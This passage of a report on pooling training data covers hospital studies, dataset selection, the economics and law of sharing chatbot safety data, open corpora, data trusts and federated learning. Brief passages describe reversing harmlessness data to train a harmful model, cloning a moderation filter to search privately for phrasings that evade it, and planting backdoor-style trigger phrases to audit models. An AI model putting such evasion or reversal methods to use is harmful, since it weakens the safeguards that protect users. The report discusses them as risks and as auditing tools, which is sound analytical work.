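Compton and colleagues tried balancing in all 108 settings. It improved the pooled model in 45 of the 47 settings where pooling had done harm, but the pooled model became better than the single-hospital model in only 33 of those. Balancing made the model worse in 26 of the 61 settings where pooling hadn't done harm, probably because it threw away useful scans. Overall, the share of settings where pooling lowered worst-group accuracy fell from 43% to 27%. With the amount of data held constant, it fell from 51% to 16%. A developer could instead keep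 every scan and weight some more heavily in training, but the team did not test this.

Hospitals can also differ in ways that balancing doesn't address. *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival* describes a model for critically ill patients on continuous dialysis. The model's AUC fell from 0.835 at the hospital where it was trained to 0.633 at another, although the outcome it predicted was about equally common at both (52%). The patients, the treatments or the way staff recorded them must have differed.

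### Choosing which sources to add

Suppose a hospital has used up its own records and can borrow from several others. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the choice as a trade-off. More records reduce the random error that comes from a small sample, but records from a different population pull the model away from the patients it will serve. In the simplest version of their argument, the distance between the training data and those patients is a weighted average:

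distance of the pool = (own share × own distance) + (borrowed share × borrowed distance).

If a hospital has 1,500 records at a distance of 0.1 from its patients and adds 4,500 at a distance of 0.5, the combined dataset's distance is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4. The dataset is now four times as large but also four times as far from the hospital's patients. Real measures of distance don't average exactly this way, but the team proves that, for a broad family of them, adding a sufficiently different source still increases the distance.

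They tested this on 12 American hospitals, with models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die. Adding one particular hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. To predict such effects in advance, they trained a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from those of the hospital that wanted more data. They then took the candidate's records and averaged the probability the classifier gave to the correct hospital. An average near 0.5 means the classifier can barely tell the two hospitals apart, and an average near 1 means they are very different. A hospital can compute this from a small sample before arranging to share everything.

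At one hospital, a model trained on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a random mixture left it unchanged. Comparing the hospitals by age, sex, race or death rate was not a reliable way to choose which data to add.

The score is only a rough guide. Its correlation with the loss of performance at another hospital had a magnitude of 0.30, so it explains about 9% of the variation. Using it also doesn't help every group of patients. Adding the three most similar sources raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 58% to 83% at one hospital but lowered it from 75% to 50% at another. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the drop. The type of model matters too, since one neural network improved slightly even with data from the least similar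 hospitals.

### Diversity and the number of sources

People often cite research on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to support the claim that diverse data makes models robust. When researchers rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, while CLIP lost only 6. The difference is CLIP's effective robustness, which is how much more accurate it is on the new test than other models with the same accuracy on the original.

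CLIP differed from earlier models in ways that might explain its robustness, including the size of its training set, its use of captions and its training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one model on the captions and another on the usual labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP. They then trained a model on 15 million photographs from the website Flickr, using captions only to label a small share of them by looking up category names. This model was nearly as accurate as a CLIP model trained on the same photographs and about as robust. They concluded that CLIP's more diverse training images were the main cause of its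 robustness.

Their experiments show convincingly that the choice of images matters more than the captions. They are weaker evidence that diversity helps, because the team switched datasets instead of varying only diversity. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. How people select images can matter more than how many sources they use, since much of ImageNet also comes from Flickr and the more robust dataset didn't need more contributors.

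In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections, including Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and on combinations of them. No source was best at everything. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the most robustness to objects in unusual settings. Mixing sources gave intermediate results rather than combining their strengths. When the team combined 7.5 million images from Flickr with 7.5 million from a general web collection, the model's robustness fell between the levels for the two sources, and it still did when they used all 30 million images from both.

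Their theory explains why in a simple case. Each dataset teaches a linear classifier a direction, *θ*, that separates two categories. Training on *n*₁ examples from one dataset and *n*₂ from another gives the average direction

(*n*₁*θ*₁ + *n*₂*θ*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

and they prove that the resulting robustness lies between those of the two datasets. Their advice is to test each source separately and then take more from the better ones.

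Dilution is a smaller drawback than it sounds. Effective robustness doesn't count the ordinary accuracy gains that come with more data, so a model trained on a larger mixture could still make fewer mistakes overall. A developer who doesn't know what conditions a model will face may also prefer intermediate results everywhere to excellent results on sketches and poor results on everything else.

### Safety data for chatbots

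The same mechanism could affect companies that pool examples of harmful requests. Suppose 10% of the conversations from an English-language company are harmful, compared with 50% of those from a Hindi-language company. These rates match the disease rates in the hospital example, and language takes the place of the scanner's letter. A model trained on both sets could learn to treat Hindi as a sign of danger, then refuse ordinary questions in Hindi and accept requests in English too readily. This is an inference from the hospital studies, but Chehbouni and colleagues found related faults in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data.

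This problem is easier to fix than it is in medicine, because a company can write or translate harmless Hindi requests until the proportions match, whereas a hospital can't create more sick patients. Translation can leave clues of its own, such as stiff phrasing, so some of the added requests should come from real users.

The experiments on misaligned language models give some reason to want varied safety examples. Good examples on one subject, such as health or misuse, seemed to help less with others, such as insecure code or deception. Another developer's examples might fill gaps that more examples of the same kind wouldn't.

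### When pooling is likely to help

Contributors need common labels, applied in the same way, before they combine their data. The nine companies in the accident study used different variables and category names, so SafetyAI's staff converted them all to one scheme. In the study by Zech and colleagues, "pneumonia" may have meant something slightly different at each source, because curators labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand, while separate programs labelled those from NIH and Mount Sinai using the doctors' reports. Chatbot developers disagree much more about what counts as harmful, so they would need to label a shared sample and compare their answers before combining their data.

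Each outcome should be about equally common in every source, or the developer should correct for the difference. Collecting more of the underrepresented cases is better than deleting the surplus, because deletion discards a lot of data when one contributor has few bad outcomes.

Every record should also keep its source, stored separately from the text or image that the model sees. Without the source, nobody can compare outcome rates between contributors, reweight a contributor or remove one whose data turns out to be faulty. Developers can also use the recorded sources to test whether a classifier can guess the source from the content. If it can, and outcome rates differ between sources, the model can use the source as a shortcut to predict the outcome.

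Finally, developers should test the model separately on the good and bad outcomes from each source, and on at least one source that contributed no data. This takes more data than it may seem. With 100 cases in a group, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. With Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, the margin would be about 16 points. At a hospital where 10% of patients are sick, finding 100 sick patients requires about 1,000 scans. Each contributor should also keep a model trained only on its own data as a baseline, since that model may be better for the contributor's own cases or worth combining with the pooled model.

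## Why would developers share safety data, and why do they share so little?

A company that has paid for good safety data, such as examples of good answers to harmful requests, may not want to give it to competitors. Such data is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so if one developer published it, every other developer could use it, including those that had spent nothing on safety. Some researchers argue that developers should publish it anyway, or that the public should pay for it.

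### Safety data as a public good

Anthropic made an early case for sharing in 2022, when it introduced its Helpful and Harmless data. Bai and colleagues wrote that companies should keep data for alignment (making models behave as people intend) separate from their commercial data and share it openly. Their main reason was scientific, since outsiders can't check a claim about safety training without the data behind it, and knowledge that stays inside separate companies spreads slowly. They also worried that if safety became a commercial moat, an advantage that protects a company from competitors, the industry as a whole could become less safe.

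Bai and colleagues also had a political reason for sharing data, which was that private companies were deciding out of public view how an AI system should behave. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could instead collect people's preferences and give more of society a say in how it collected them. They called this idea speculative. Anthropic followed its own advice, publishing the helpfulness data with the paper and the harmlessness data later.

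*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) describes the safety of AI systems as a public good, which means that nobody has to pay to benefit from it and that one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. If a chatbot refuses to help plan political violence, people who have never used it are safer. The developer pays for that safety but receives only part of the benefit, so each developer has a reason to free-ride by leaving the work to others.

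Chan and colleagues add that a developer who takes time to collect safety data may fall behind one who doesn't. Their example is Microsoft, which was the first large company to build a chatbot into its search engine, even though the chatbot was sometimes aggressive and manipulative. One example can't establish the pattern, and they acknowledge that it depends on how customers react to unsafe products, which nobody had studied enough. They want a public data trust, a national body that would license training data to companies. The trust would also fund safety-enhancing data and give it away. Publishing the data would also let outsiders find faults in it.

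The dataset becomes a public good only when someone publishes it. Until then, the owner can exclude others or charge them for access, so economists would call it a club good.

### Splitting the cost

Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they value it at $20 million, twice its cost, but a developer who built it alone would lose $6 million. If all five split the cost, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead.

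The table shows what happens if the dataset will be public and some of the five refuse to pay.

| Developers who pay | Cost to each | Net gain for each payer | Net gain for each non-payer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |

Any one of the five developers would do better by dropping out, as long as the other four went ahead. A group of three can be stable, because if one left, the other two would lose money by continuing, so they would give up and nobody would have the dataset. But every developer would rather be one of the two who pay nothing, so all five may wait for the others to build the dataset and it may never get built.

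Restricting the dataset to developers who pay removes the temptation to refuse, since a developer who refuses then gets 0 instead of 4. But start-ups and university groups that can't afford the fee have to train without the dataset.

Competition makes the bargain harder. Suppose one of the five already handles dangerous requests better than the rest, and this lead brings in customers worth 3. Joining the pool would give that developer 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, so it stays out. The other four could build a dataset without it, but probably a worse one. A developer gains from joining only if

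value of the dataset − share of the cost − value of the lead it gives up > 0.

With equal shares, this fails for any developer whose lead is worth more than 2. If the customers that the leader loses go to the other four, the group's total gain is unchanged, and the four can afford to pay for the leader's cooperation. They could pay 2.50 each and let the leader join free, which would leave it with a gain of 1.

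However, if the extra competition only lowers prices, the leader's loss benefits customers but not the other developers. Once the lead is worth more than 10, the leader loses more than the whole group gains from pooling, so no way of splitting the cost satisfies everyone. The case for government funding is strongest here, because the dataset might still be worth having for the public.

A developer that has already built the dataset for its own use has spent the money, and publishing the data won't make its own model any safer. It has a reason to publish only if it gets something else in return, such as a better reputation, corrections from outsiders, or a lower risk that a competitor's scandal will damage the whole industry. Leading developers are probably closer to this position than to that of the five who start from nothing.

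### What car companies are afraid of revealing

Whether these bargains work depends largely on how much companies think their lead is worth. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines this through 2023 interviews with twelve people who develop self-driving vehicles at twelve organisations. The interviews were about records of crashes and near-crashes, which companies rarely share beyond the little that the law requires.

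All twelve interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One thought it wasteful that so many test cars record the same streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. But most were unwilling to publish their data because of what a competitor could learn from it. Privacy was a lesser obstacle, since most of the companies already blur faces, and Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that it is sometimes an excuse.

They described four kinds of secrets in the data. The first is how a company defines danger. One team, for example, searched its recordings for people lying on the road, because a cyclist or motorcyclist usually ends up there after a serious collision. The data can also reveal the design of sensors and models, including unreleased prototypes. It shows where the system fails, and it contains evidence about who was legally responsible for a collision, often a driver who was looking at a phone.

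Companies also spend a lot of money to make raw recordings useful. One had an annotation department of 600 to 700 people. Some keep data whose value they don't yet know, in case it turns out to matter. None of the twelve reported using outside crash or near-crash data to design their vehicles.

These are beliefs about competitive advantage, and the study didn't measure what any company would lose. One interviewee said "everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage", and some of them must be wrong about how large theirs is. If each of the five developers in the example overestimated its lead at 3, they would all refuse a deal that would benefit every one of them. The sample is also small and Western. The researchers found the twelve interviewees through personal contacts, and three had academic affiliations.

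The free-riding argument doesn't fully fit the interviews. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will spend too little on safety because customers may not reward it, but car companies expect safety to sell. They therefore invest heavily in safety data and keep it secret, so the problem is getting them to share the data rather than build it. Chatbot companies may be somewhere in between. A bank might pay more for a model that won't embarrass it, but few people choose a chatbot for its refusals.

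A dataset of successful attacks on a chatbot, much like a dataset of car crashes, would reveal the company's rules, its model's weaknesses and perhaps evidence for a lawsuit. Nobody interviewed for the car study worked on chatbots, so this is only an analogy.

Volvo let other manufacturers use its patented seat belt design, and people often mention this as a counterexample. Volvo gave up income but not secrecy, because patents are already public. A company that publishes its crash data gives up both. Several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academic researchers, which would improve the company's reputation while exposing less to competitors.

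### Open projects also keep data back

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and found many of the same habits even among developers who give their models away. Organisations were reluctant to share curated data because it had taken so long to prepare and seemed to give them an advantage. The researchers concluded that developers use more shared data than they contribute. The free-riding argument predicts this, but the conclusion is an impression from interviews, since nobody counted the datasets.

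Copyright also limits sharing, because a developer may be able to train on a text without having the right to redistribute it. Post-training, which uses most of the safety data, was among the least collaborative stages. Organisations did most of this work internally, apart from a few exchanges such as sending an unfinished model to trusted partners for testing.

Developers shared benchmarks much more readily than training data. A developer from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) said that her team couldn't write every benchmark it needed, so it relied on other people's. Unlike training data, a benchmark also becomes more useful to its owner when competitors adopt it, because the scores can then be compared.

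BAAI also provides the best example of sharing that worked. It published Infinity Instruct, a general instruction dataset for post-training, and within three months outside developers had used it to train more than 130 models. BAAI was pleased that many of them released their own models. That may be reason enough for a research institute to share data, but a company that sells access to its model would benefit less from those releases. Infinity Instruct isn't a safety dataset, so its popularity doesn't show that developers would adopt safety data as eagerly.

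### Competition law

Even companies that want to cooperate may worry that doing so would be illegal. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, exists partly to stop rivals from making private deals at their customers' expense. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an investigation can deter useful safety work, even if the companies would win the case. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

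Felstead surveys several kinds of cooperation:

- testing each other's models;
- reporting incidents and near misses to each other;
- exchanging safety methods and ways of measuring them;
- pooling computing power for safety work;
- building models together for use in safety tests;
- agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold;
- setting common technical standards.

He favours legislation and official guidance that allow such cooperation, including safe harbours, which are rules that protect companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. He examines legal concerns about agreements that restrict output, fix prices or divide up a market, and about exchanges of competitively sensitive information.

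American courts treat price fixing and market division between competitors as illegal in themselves. They weigh the benefits of most other cooperation against the harm to competition. By these standards, an agreement to pause development looks legally risky because it limits what the companies produce. A shared set of harmful requests and good answers looks much safer, especially if it is open to everyone and contains nothing about prices, customers or future products. A private exchange between the two largest companies would be harder to defend, as it could reveal unreleased products and put smaller rivals at a disadvantage.

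The law has also become less clear. In 2024, the American agencies withdrew guidelines from 2000 that recognised that cooperation between competitors can benefit consumers. European rules similarly recognise the benefits of joint research, particularly when the partners have complementary skills.

Competition law may discourage companies from building joint safety datasets, because its rules on collusion apply to agreements between competitors. It does little to explain why companies don't publish their own safety data, since a company that decides alone to publish has made no agreement with a competitor.

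### What developers have released

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 100 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, so there is no general shortage. But it found a clear lack of non-English datasets and of naturalistic ones, which resemble what people really type into a chatbot. Companies with many users have the most data of the naturalistic kind, but privacy is a more serious obstacle to releasing it than to releasing other safety data.

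Anthropic's preference dataset has about 170,000 comparisons. *BeaverTails* (Ji and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Peking University, adds safety labels to more than 330,000 question-answer pairs. For refusals, *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) provides 262,000 synthetic requests and responses. Some of the requests look dangerous but are harmless, so that a model also learns when not to refuse.

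Moderation datasets label text as acceptable or harmful and are mainly useful for training filters. *WildGuard* (Han and colleagues, 2024) includes 92,000 labelled examples. OpenAI released 1,680 test examples with its 2022 paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, but did not release its training set.

It is unclear how much safety data the leading companies released in 2025 and 2026, and the known cases are mixed. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data for Olmo 3, but it is a non-profit. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 without their training data. Nvidia published *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), with more than 34,000 labelled exchanges between people and language models. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so it benefits when other companies' models succeed and is hurt less by losing the lead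 described in the cost-sharing example.

The largest developers have been more open to other forms of cooperation. Felstead points to a 2025 pilot in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced an agreement to share information about safety. Felstead notes that few details of how the agreement works are public.

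Security specialists would like more exchanges of this kind. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible improvements to AI security. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations, though independent reviewers checked for bias. The ranking covers warnings between organisations, so it doesn't show that the experts also want companies to share training data.

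### The case for holding back

Companies also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to profit, most obviously that other people could misuse the data. Bai and colleagues point out that if a developer can train a model to be harmless, someone else can "flip the sign" and train it to be harmful, although in the previous section of their paper they wrote that no such argument seemed to apply to alignment data. Researchers had already reversed the training goal this way by accident while fine-tuning GPT-2, when a bug flipped the reward and the model learned to write fluent text with a negative tone.

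Someone could easily reverse Anthropic's harmlessness data to train a model to prefer harmful answers, since crowdworkers marked the more harmful answer in each pair. Publishing such data probably adds little danger when the answers are rude or offensive, because people can already remove a model's refusals cheaply. It adds more when the answers contain accurate information about weapons, as with the biology documents that *Deep Ignorance* withheld. A developer could publish the dangerous requests with good refusals and leave out the harmful answers, but a model trained on this version couldn't learn from the contrast between good and bad answers.

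Safety data can also help a weaker company build a better product. In Anthropic's experiments, training on both halves of the data improved the larger models' scores on nearly every standard test. A competitor who received such data for free could spend the savings on making its model more capable. It could also use only the helpful half, and Bai and colleagues found that models trained this way were much easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. Releasing safety data can help smaller companies make safer models, but it also helps less careful companies compete.

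Publication may also help attackers. Someone who has the training data for a moderation filter can build a copy of the filter, then try thousands of phrasings in private until one gets through. The company can't see these attempts and may learn of the weakness only after someone has used it. This is a good reason to share recent attacks only with trusted organisations, but a weaker reason to hide ordinary examples of polite refusals, which anyone can collect by asking the chatbot.

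Finally, safety data becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic collected its comparisons in three rounds, by having crowdworkers talk to its models. In the last round, it updated those models about once a week, and the fresh data produced noticeably better assistants. One reason is that old comparisons often involve bad answers that a newer model wouldn't give. Anthropic's preference models were less accurate at choosing between two good answers than between answers in general, so a later developer would need new comparisons between good answers.

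Data can also become easier to share as it ages. A company that won't publish this month's attacks might publish last year's, because by then it has fixed the weaknesses and competitors have less to learn. This works only if the data loses its commercial value faster than its value for safety. Examples of how to answer someone who is thinking about suicide should stay useful for years, but a trick that fooled one version of one chatbot may be useless to everyone by the time its owner is willing to release it.

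## How can datasets be pooled in practice?

A developer can share a dataset by publishing it, giving it to a public body, training on it jointly with others while keeping the data private, or letting only vetted people use it.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who can inspect it | Who can withdraw it | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open release | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone | Nobody, once copies exist | Whoever builds it, often with grants |
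| Public trust | A public body | The trust and the developers it licenses | The trust, for future models | Developers, through royalties, and taxpayers |
| Joint training on private data | Each contributor | Only that contributor | Each contributor, for future training and sometimes for finished models | Each contributor, plus whoever coordinates |
| Restricted access | The owner or a secure facility | Vetted users | The owner or facility | Mostly governments and research funders |

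### Open release

Datasets called "open" are often less open than people assume. In June 2024, EleutherAI and Mozilla, the foundation behind Firefox, brought together 30 researchers and practitioners to agree on good practice. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) describes three tiers of openness. In the lowest, the builders disclose enough for others to rebuild something similar. In the middle tier, which includes Dolma and FineWeb, people can also download the data. Only the top tier lets everyone legally reuse and share each document. Dolma falls short of this tier, though many people think it qualifies, because its licence covers only the collection and the people who wrote the web pages keep their copyright.

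The group agreed on seven principles. Dataset builders should support competition, make their work reproducible, minimise harm while respecting people's wishes about their data, improve diversity, give something back to contributors, work with like-minded organisations and preserve data for the long term. Some of these conflict. For example, if people can withdraw their pages at any time, the dataset keeps changing, and nobody can repeat an old experiment on the same text.

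*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about eight terabytes, mostly in English, from 30 sources such as research papers, court decisions, old books and program code. The team accepted only text that is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or changes. They also left out text written by language models, because its legal status is unsettled. Their biggest difficulty was "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. They used a program to find web pages that mentioned a suitable licence, but the licence often covered only a photograph on the page. They therefore checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

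Kandpal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Comma, on a trillion tokens of this text. It beat models of similar size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on code and academic knowledge but less well on everyday situations, probably because few hobby sites and personal blogs have open licences. To train a second version on two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than either version on most tests. Openly licensed text was enough to match typical small models from 2023, but there is too little of it to train models at today's scale.

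*Common Corpus* is larger and covers more languages. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) collected about two trillion tokens for it, including at least ten billion in each of nine languages. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B at recognising grammatical sentences (79.7% against 79.9%). But on two tests of everyday reasoning, where guessing scores 50%, it scored 53% and 54%, while Gemma scored 59% on both. Langlais and colleagues say the corpus is large enough only for small models.

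The two teams also disagree about what counts as properly licensed. Most of the scientific papers in Common Corpus came through OpenAlex, a catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues rejected because its licence information is unreliable.

Libraries are another source. Institutional Books, from Harvard Law School Library's Institutional Data Initiative, contains 983,004 public-domain volumes and 242 billion tokens. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) analyses the books but doesn't test a language model trained on them. At least 60% of the full collection dates from 1820 to 1920. A medical handbook from 1880 can give dangerous advice even if its provenance is fully documented, so developers need to check the content as well as the rights.

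Institutional Books is also less open than its public-domain status suggests. The terms on the Institutional Data Initiative's *institutional-books-1.0* download page require users to give contact details and forbid them to redistribute the text or use it commercially without first contacting the initiative. In September 2026, the initiative and Boston Public Library added a dataset of 1.47 million newspaper scans from 1795 to 1930, with over 16 billion tokens (English, 2026, *Historical newspapers dataset released*). This dataset is valuable but very small compared with the trillions of tokens in a pretraining run.

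Open release is the best arrangement for quality control, because outsiders can look for faults that the builders missed. But nobody can recall the copies. The program that Langlais and colleagues used to remove personal details at first recognised only 55% to 60% of the texts containing phone numbers. Extra rules raised this to 85%, but any phone numbers the program missed remain in the copies people have downloaded.

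### A shrinking supply of web text

Most developers rely on web text that has no open licence, and website owners are increasingly trying to stop them from collecting it. The usual method is a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that the owner wants to exclude. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that in September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites excluded OpenAI's training crawler in these files and 9.5% excluded Common Crawl's. Among the top thousand, 25.2% excluded OpenAI's.

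A 2026 survey by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, covered 11,100 popular landing pages. It found that 12.7% of sites excluded at least one AI crawler by name, another 27.2% excluded all crawlers, and only 1.8% explicitly welcomed AI. This survey and the earlier one used different samples, so the difference between their results doesn't measure growth.

Website owners have a good reason to object, because AI companies send them far fewer visitors for each page taken than search engines do. In mid-2025, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor the company sent to a site, OpenAI's fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default.

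The restrictions affect some kinds of text more than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets with a high rating for factual reporting excluded OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those with a low rating. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. But the share of FineWeb text that passed the FineWeb-Edu threshold for educational quality rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so a developer who tracked only the educational score would miss the loss of reliable news.

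Owners have limited control over what happens to their pages. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that an opt-out also comes too late for models already trained on a page. Several newspapers, including *Le Monde* and the *Washington Post*, block most AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's, which pays for a licence. If such deals become the norm, good web text will go to the companies that can afford it, which strengthens the case for a public body that negotiates for everyone.

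### A public trust

Chan and colleagues propose a data trust that would collect web text and human feedback from crowdworkers, and license both to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. Some of the money would go to people whose work the models depend on, much as a Canadian levy on blank cassettes and CDs pays musicians.

Developers would have little reason to pay if they could still collect the same text themselves. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping unworkable, so they suggest a law requiring commercial developers to get the trust's permission to train on scraped text. A weaker option is a voluntary label similar to Fair Trade. The trust could also attract developers by offering text they couldn't otherwise use legally.

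The trust would then have to check that each developer had used the trust's data and nothing else. To test the first part, it could hide secret phrases in the data, each followed by an arbitrary answer, and see whether the finished model gives those answers when prompted with the phrases. This could work, since it is a harmless version of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with a few hundred documents. But a developer could still pass the test after mixing the trust's data with its own.

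To rule out other data, the developer would save copies of the model throughout training and record which data it used between each copy and the next. The trust would repeat the training for some of these intervals and compare the results with the saved copies. Suppose a run has 1,000 equal intervals and the developer used outside data in ten. If the trust repeats 50 intervals at random, it has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and this takes 5% as much computing power as the original run. The trust could improve its chances by choosing the intervals in which the model changed most, but no known method guarantees that it will detect outside data.

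Finally, the trust has to confirm that the model it checked is the one the public uses. A cloud company could compare fingerprints of the two models' parameters. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the trust can do little if the developer runs the model on its own computers and keeps the parameters secret.

The trust's staff could inspect all the data, document it and keep hazardous text separate. This is an advantage over leaving the work to each developer, but it depends on one institution being competent and independent. Companies might lobby the trust, and a government might press it to remove embarrassing facts.

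### What governments have built

Chan and colleagues knew of no trust for AI training data in 2023, and no government seems to have set up the kind they proposed since. Governments have mostly tried to increase the supply of data without controlling access to the web or charging royalties.

The British government has promised a National Data Library to make public-sector data easier to use. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) recommended starting with at least five valuable public datasets. Such data could help people who build models for health or transport, but public records can't replace the web as a source of pretraining data. France has supported open release, and its culture ministry was among the backers of Common Corpus.

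China's programme is much larger. The National Data Administration, a government agency founded in 2023, coordinates the construction of "high-quality datasets" for AI in industries such as health care and manufacturing. In August 2025 it reported that the country had more than 35,000 such datasets, totalling over 400 petabytes, or about 50,000 times the size of the Common Pile. Much of this may be images, video and sensor readings, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much text they contain. The totals also don't measure how accurate the data is or how many developers can use it. Like the trust, the programme is national in scale, but it is closer to an industrial policy than to a body that bargains with developers on the public's behalf.

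### Training without handing data over

Hospitals often can't give patient records to anyone, including a public trust. Federated learning lets them train a shared model without handing over the records. McMahan and colleagues introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017).

Suppose two hospitals want to predict which patients will need oxygen, using a model with one weight for breathing rate and one for age. A coordinator sends both hospitals the same starting weights. Each trains the model on its own patients and sends back the new weights. The coordinator then averages them in proportion to the number of patients:

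new weight = (300 × weight from A + 100 × weight from B) / 400.

| | Breathing rate | Age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Hospital A, 300 patients | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Hospital B, 100 patients | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The averaged weights become the starting point for the next round, and the process repeats until the model stops improving. In this round, the hospitals moved the weight for age in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled out the changes. Their patients may differ, or one hospital may have recorded ages wrongly. The coordinator can see that the hospitals' changes conflict but can't look at the records to find out why.

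Privacy protection can hide disagreements between hospitals' updates. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a model update, so many systems encrypt the updates in a way that reveals only their sum. This doesn't help when only two hospitals take part, because each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. It works much better with twenty, but the coordinator then can't tell which hospital sent a faulty or malicious update.

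The best-known medical trial was EXAM, which Dayan, Roth and colleagues described in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (2021). Twenty institutions trained a model to predict patients' oxygen needs from chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results. Its average AUC across the sites was 16% higher than that of models trained at a single site, and its generalisability, meaning performance on other institutions' patients, was 38% higher. Nobody combined the records in one place, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary pooling would have done better.

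Later projects were larger. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (2022), Pati, Baid and colleagues used brain scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites. Their model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons target 33% better than one trained on public scans. *MELLODDY* (2023) is more relevant to AI companies because its participants were competitors. Ten drug companies jointly trained models on more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements, and all ten got better predictions overall. Predictions improved most for tests of a drug's safety and of how the body processes it.

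A federation can still do some quality control. Each contributor can run the same cleaning program on its own data and report simple counts. In the earlier example of the scanner that printed a letter on its images, the two hospitals could notice the difference in disease rates by exchanging only their numbers of sick and healthy patients. Contributors can also look for shared documents by comparing hashes, although an outsider can sometimes guess a short text from its hash. These checks work only if contributors report honestly, and they don't let an independent reader judge whether the labels are right.

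### Modules that a contributor can remove

Federated averaging makes it difficult for contributors to withdraw their data, because every contributor's data affects the same parameters. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI address this in *FlexOlmo* (2025) by keeping each contributor's influence in a separate part of the model.

Everyone starts with the same model, trained on public data. A contributor copies some of its layers to make a new module, called an expert, and trains the expert on private data while the public model stays fixed. Because the contributors all train alongside the same public model, their experts can work together later, even if each trains at a different time. The coordinator then combines the experts in one network, where a component called a router decides how much each one contributes to each token. If the router gives the public expert a weight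 of 0.5, a news expert 0.3 and a code expert 0.2, the output is

0.5 × public + 0.3 × news + 0.2 × code.

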